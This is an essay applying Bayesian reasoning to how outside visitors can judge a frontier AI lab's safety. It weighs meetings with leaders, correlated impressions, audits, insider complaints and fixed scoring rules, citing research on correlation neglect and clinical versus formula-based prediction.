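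A bad enough audit is weaker evidence than a meeting. If 98 percent of safe labs and 96 percent of unsafe ones would pass, a pass raises the probability that a lab is safe from the original 41 percent to only 41.5, compared with 41.9 after the meeting.

### Ten pleasant meetings

Suppose the official meets ten people at the lab instead, and each leaves an impression of the leaders' sincerity with the same likelihood ratio of 1.15. If the impressions were independent, their combined ratio would be about 4.1. The official's confidence that the leaders are sincere would rise from 70 percent to about 90, and the chance that the lab is safe would rise from 41 percent to about 47.

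An official's impressions of ten employees at the same company aren't independent. The same company hired all ten, and the same leaders explain its decisions to them. The same official also judges them all, so a tendency to warm to clever, worried people would affect all ten impressions.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. If the sources are equally accurate and their errors are all equally correlated, a standard formula gives that number:

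equivalent independent sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.6, again only illustrative, ten meetings are worth about 1.6 independent ones. Their combined ratio is then roughly 1.25, and the chance that the lab is safe stays at about 42 percent. Two independent impressions would have a slightly higher ratio of 1.32. Clemen and Winkler also found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. Here even a hundred meetings would be worth less than 1.7 independent ones.

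People often fail to make this correction, even when they have everything they need. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants, mostly students in Bonn, to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each of which combined A's estimate with that of one other computer. This second group knew how the averages were made and had to pass a quiz on it, so they could have worked out the original estimates.

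In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average about 9.9 because computer A's high estimate is part of all four. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Enke and Zimmermann scored participants on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the shared source and 1 means ignoring it. The median score was 0.05 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. Tripling the payments didn't help.

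But this mistake is fairly easy to prevent. Working with both kinds of information drew participants' attention to the difference, and the vast majority then gave sensible answers. Most of them could do the arithmetic but hadn't noticed that they needed to. A delegation returning from a lab could get a similar benefit by asking how each person with a favourable opinion came to hold it. If eight of ten employees trust the chief executive because of the same speech to staff, their opinions amount to a single piece of evidence.

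### The argument from discretion

There is a serious case for giving character more weight than the worked estimate does. Rules can't cover every decision a lab will face, so somebody has to use judgment. Somebody also has to set up the outside checks, give the auditors real access, and obey the checks even when that hurts the lab. People who make this case add that leaders who are hard to corrupt shape the incentives around them, so good character may lead to good structure. They also think the claim that incentives decide everything is self-defeating, since nobody would then try to create better ones.

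The argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Leaders will face important decisions that no rule settles.
2. Their character will strongly affect those decisions and how well the checks on them work.
3. People differ a lot in how easily power and money corrupt them.
4. Outsiders can tell in advance who will resist.

Rules can determine who makes a decision, who must hear about it first and who can veto it, even when nobody could have foreseen that decision. They do leave gaps, such as how Anthropic's directors should balance profit against the public good.

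Leaders' character can also affect how informative a check is, which the worked estimate left out. Suppose sincere leaders show auditors everything, so that only 20 percent of their unsafe labs pass the demanding audit, while insincere leaders hide enough for 70 percent of theirs to pass. About 40 percent of unsafe labs still pass overall. But a lab that passes now has an 80 percent chance of being safe if its leaders are sincere, and only a 22 percent chance if they aren't. An official who knew whether the leaders were sincere would therefore learn far more from the audit. But the official can't confidently judge sincerity from a meeting, so meeting leaders who seem honest would raise the chance that a lab that passed is safe only from 58 percent to 60.

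People probably differ in how power affects them, though nobody seems to have good figures. One person who holds this view guessed, off the cuff, that about a quarter of the leaders in effective altruism are unusually hard to corrupt, and somewhat fewer at its most ambitious organisations. Even if that is right, meeting a leader would do little to show whether they are one of them. If a meeting were as informative about corruptibility as it is about lying, a generous assumption, a good impression would raise the chance that a leader is unusually hard to corrupt from 25 percent to about 28.

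The weakest part of the argument is the claim that outsiders can pick out such people. Founders usually put themselves in charge, so an outsider can't assume that anyone chose them for their character. Employers who screen people still hire many who later do wrong. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own organisations. *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (ASIS International, 2026) reports that 88 percent of the fraudsters who had gone through a background check before being hired had raised no red flags. People can therefore pass a check and later commit fraud, and most of these checks presumably looked at records rather than charm. The figure doesn't measure how well the checks work, because it leaves out the people employers turned away.

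The argument from discretion is therefore a good reason to think that leaders' character matters, and perhaps to prefer the bottom row of the table to the top one, but it doesn't make an impression formed in an afternoon any more accurate. Anyone persuaded by the argument should look harder for people who have seen the leaders give something up. They should also want firmer limits on those leaders, because a leader with wide discretion can do more harm if others misjudged their character.

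### Bad impressions and specific complaints

In the worked estimate, the official starts with a 41 percent chance of safety. Learning for certain that the leaders were sincere would raise that by 9 points, to 50 percent, while learning that they were insincere would lower it by 21 points, to 20 percent. The drop is larger than the rise because the official already expected the leaders to be sincere.

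However, a bad impression is weak evidence, nearly as weak as a good one. In the lie-detection experiments, seeming dishonest had a likelihood ratio of about 0.83, which would lower the chance of safety only to about 40 percent.

People tend to give bad information extra weight. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed research on many subjects and reported that studies of how people form impressions had repeatedly confirmed this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why It's So Hard to Shake a Bad First Impression* describes five experiments by Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien, in which people needed more evidence to conclude that someone had changed for the better than for the worse.

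Giving bad information more weight than good is a mistake when the bad information is only a nervous laugh, but it can be reasonable when it concerns conduct. Honest and dishonest people both tell the truth most of the time, so a true answer hardly distinguishes them. Suppose an honest leader gives a seriously false answer to a checkable question 2 percent of the time, through carelessness, and a dishonest one does so 20 percent of the time. The dishonest leader is then ten times as likely to give a false answer, while the honest leader is only about 1.2 times as likely to give a true one.

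Specific complaints from insiders deserve attention for the same reason, even though many turn out to be wrong. The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* from NAVEX, which runs reporting systems for employers, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation found 44 percent of the allegations it resolved to be at least partly correct. The figure was 50 percent when people gave their names and 34 percent when they didn't. Across all organisations, investigators upheld 69 percent of allegations about product quality and safety but only 16 percent of those about retaliation.

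The employers decided which allegations were correct, and they had an interest in rejecting some of them, perhaps especially claims that they had punished a whistleblower. NAVEX also leaves out cases with too little information to decide. Most of the allegations were about ordinary workplace problems, so the rates may not apply to a frontier lab.

Still, a complaint with an even chance of being false can be strong evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a lab released a model without a test its own rules required. A named employee then describes the missing test in detail, and the outsider raises the chance to 50 percent. The odds have risen from 1:19 to 1:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of 19.

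Whether the lab as a whole is unsafe is a separate question. If a complaint this serious came to light at 15 percent of unsafe labs and 5 percent of safe ones, hearing it would cut the probability that the lab is safe from 41 percent to about 19. Hearing no such complaint would raise it to about 44 percent. Failing or passing the lenient audit would have the same effect, because unsafe and safe labs would fail it at those same rates. Such complaints are rare enough that hearing none is only weak evidence of safety, but an outsider who hears one should follow it up.

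Evidence from fraud cases also supports listening to insiders. Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026) reports that 43 percent of the frauds the ACFE examined came to light through a tip. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* adds that tips were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audits, the next most common method, and that employees supplied 55 percent of the tips. The ACFE studied only detected frauds, so its figures can't show how many escaped both tips and audits.

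### Rules and intuition

Most people would assess an audit, a lab's record of kept and broken promises, two complaints and a pleasant lunch with its staff by thinking them over and forming an overall view. Psychologists call this holistic or clinical judgment. The alternative is to combine the evidence by a fixed rule, such as a formula that gives each item a set weight.

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple rules generally predicted people's behaviour at least as well as experts did. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* drew on 136 studies and reported that rules were almost always as good or better. In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published the full meta-analysis, which found that rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average.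 Depending on the analysis, rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and experts did in 6 to 16 percent. The experts did relatively worse when their information included an interview.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples in which experts and formulas had used the same kinds of information about applicants or students. The formulas' advantage was largest for job performance, which they predicted with a correlation of .44, compared with .28 for experts, although the experts knew the jobs and often had more information than the formula did. The correlations for formulas and experts were .58 and .48 for university grades, and .42 and .36 for promotions. The gap almost disappeared for other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree.

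Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. One reason is that an expert may give great weight to past achievements for one candidate and little for the next, which usually makes the predictions worse. A formula that copies the expert's average weights tends to predict better than the expert because it applies them consistently. Similarly, a visitor to a frontier lab might excuse a broken promise because the staff were candid about it, then hold a similar one against a rival lab whose staff were stiff.

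Employers can fit a formula to the records of past employees, but nobody has a list of labs that did and didn't cause catastrophes. Where cases are few, Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking the weights from published research or from the averaged judgment of several experts. Such formulas still work reasonably well when the weights are somewhat wrong, as long as each item counts in the right direction. But all the studies Kuncel and colleagues combined could compare predictions with later outcomes. A rule for judging labs hasn't been tested this way, so the case for using one rests on how well rules have done elsewhere. A rule would at least apply the same standard to every lab and let other people see and dispute the weights.

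Neumann (2021) gives the example of a simple rule that adds a test score, a grade and an interview rating with equal weights. Equal weights would be a poor choice for judging a lab's safety, because they would count a friendly lunch with staff as much as an independent audit. An impression should have its own entry, with a small weight fixed in advance, so that it can't affect the other entries without anyone noticing.

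Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override a rule. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. But people often see such exceptions where there are none. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm's advice did worse than the algorithm. A document proving that a lab had falsified a safety test would be a good reason to abandon a scoring sheet, but a feeling that the lab's leaders are exceptional people would not.

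### A procedure for visitors

A visitor can turn this research into a fairly simple routine:

1. Before the visit, read what the lab and its critics have published, and write down the chance that the lab is safe. Decide how far each kind of evidence would change that figure. Having it in writing helps to keep irrelevant detail from diluting good evidence.
2. At the lab, ask for facts that somebody else can confirm, such as who can stop a release, when they last did so, and what the outside evaluators asked to see but couldn't.
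3. Find former staff and critics without asking the lab for names. Ask them what happened on a particular occasion, how they know, and who else was there.
4. Score each kind of evidence separately, before comparing notes with other visitors. Give a single score to sources that all rely on the same person or document.
5. Combine the scores using the weights chosen beforehand. Depart from the result only because of a specific fact that the weights didn't allow for, and record that fact.

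Critics and specialist regulators are worth including in the search because insiders don't find everything. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, an earlier version of Dyck, Morse and Zingales's fraud study, credited industry regulators with revealing 16 percent of cases and the media with 14 percent.

Suppose a visitor starts with the 41 percent from the worked estimate. The lab has passed the demanding audit, which has a ratio of 2. Two former employees who left in different years each describe managers cutting short a safety test, and the visitor gives their accounts a combined ratio of 0.6. The leaders seem honest. Their apparent honesty has a ratio of 1.15 for sincerity, but only about 1.04 for safety, because sincere leaders can run unsafe labs. The odds of safety before the visit were 0.41 / 0.59, or about 0.69, so the calculation is:

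0.69 × 2 × 0.6 × 1.04 ≈ 0.87

Odds of 0.87 to 1 are a chance of about 46 percent, compared with about 45 percent without the meeting. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether the lab is safe. If the auditors had already taken the shortened tests into account, the visitor should not count the former employees' accounts again at full weight.

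How the auditor was chosen and how much access it had also affect the result. If the lab chose and paid the auditor, the visitor might treat the audit as lenient and lower its ratio from 2 to 1.12, reducing the final estimate to about 33 percent. A phone call to find out who hired the auditor could therefore change the estimate by 13 points, compared with about one point for meeting the leaders.

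Visitors who keep their scoring sheets can later check some of their predictions, such as whether the lab published the report its staff promised or held back the next model when a test went badly. They won't learn whether the lab was safe overall. But a visitor who gave each promise an 80 percent chance of being kept, and then saw the lab keep half of them, would have good reason to give less weight to a good impression at the next meeting.
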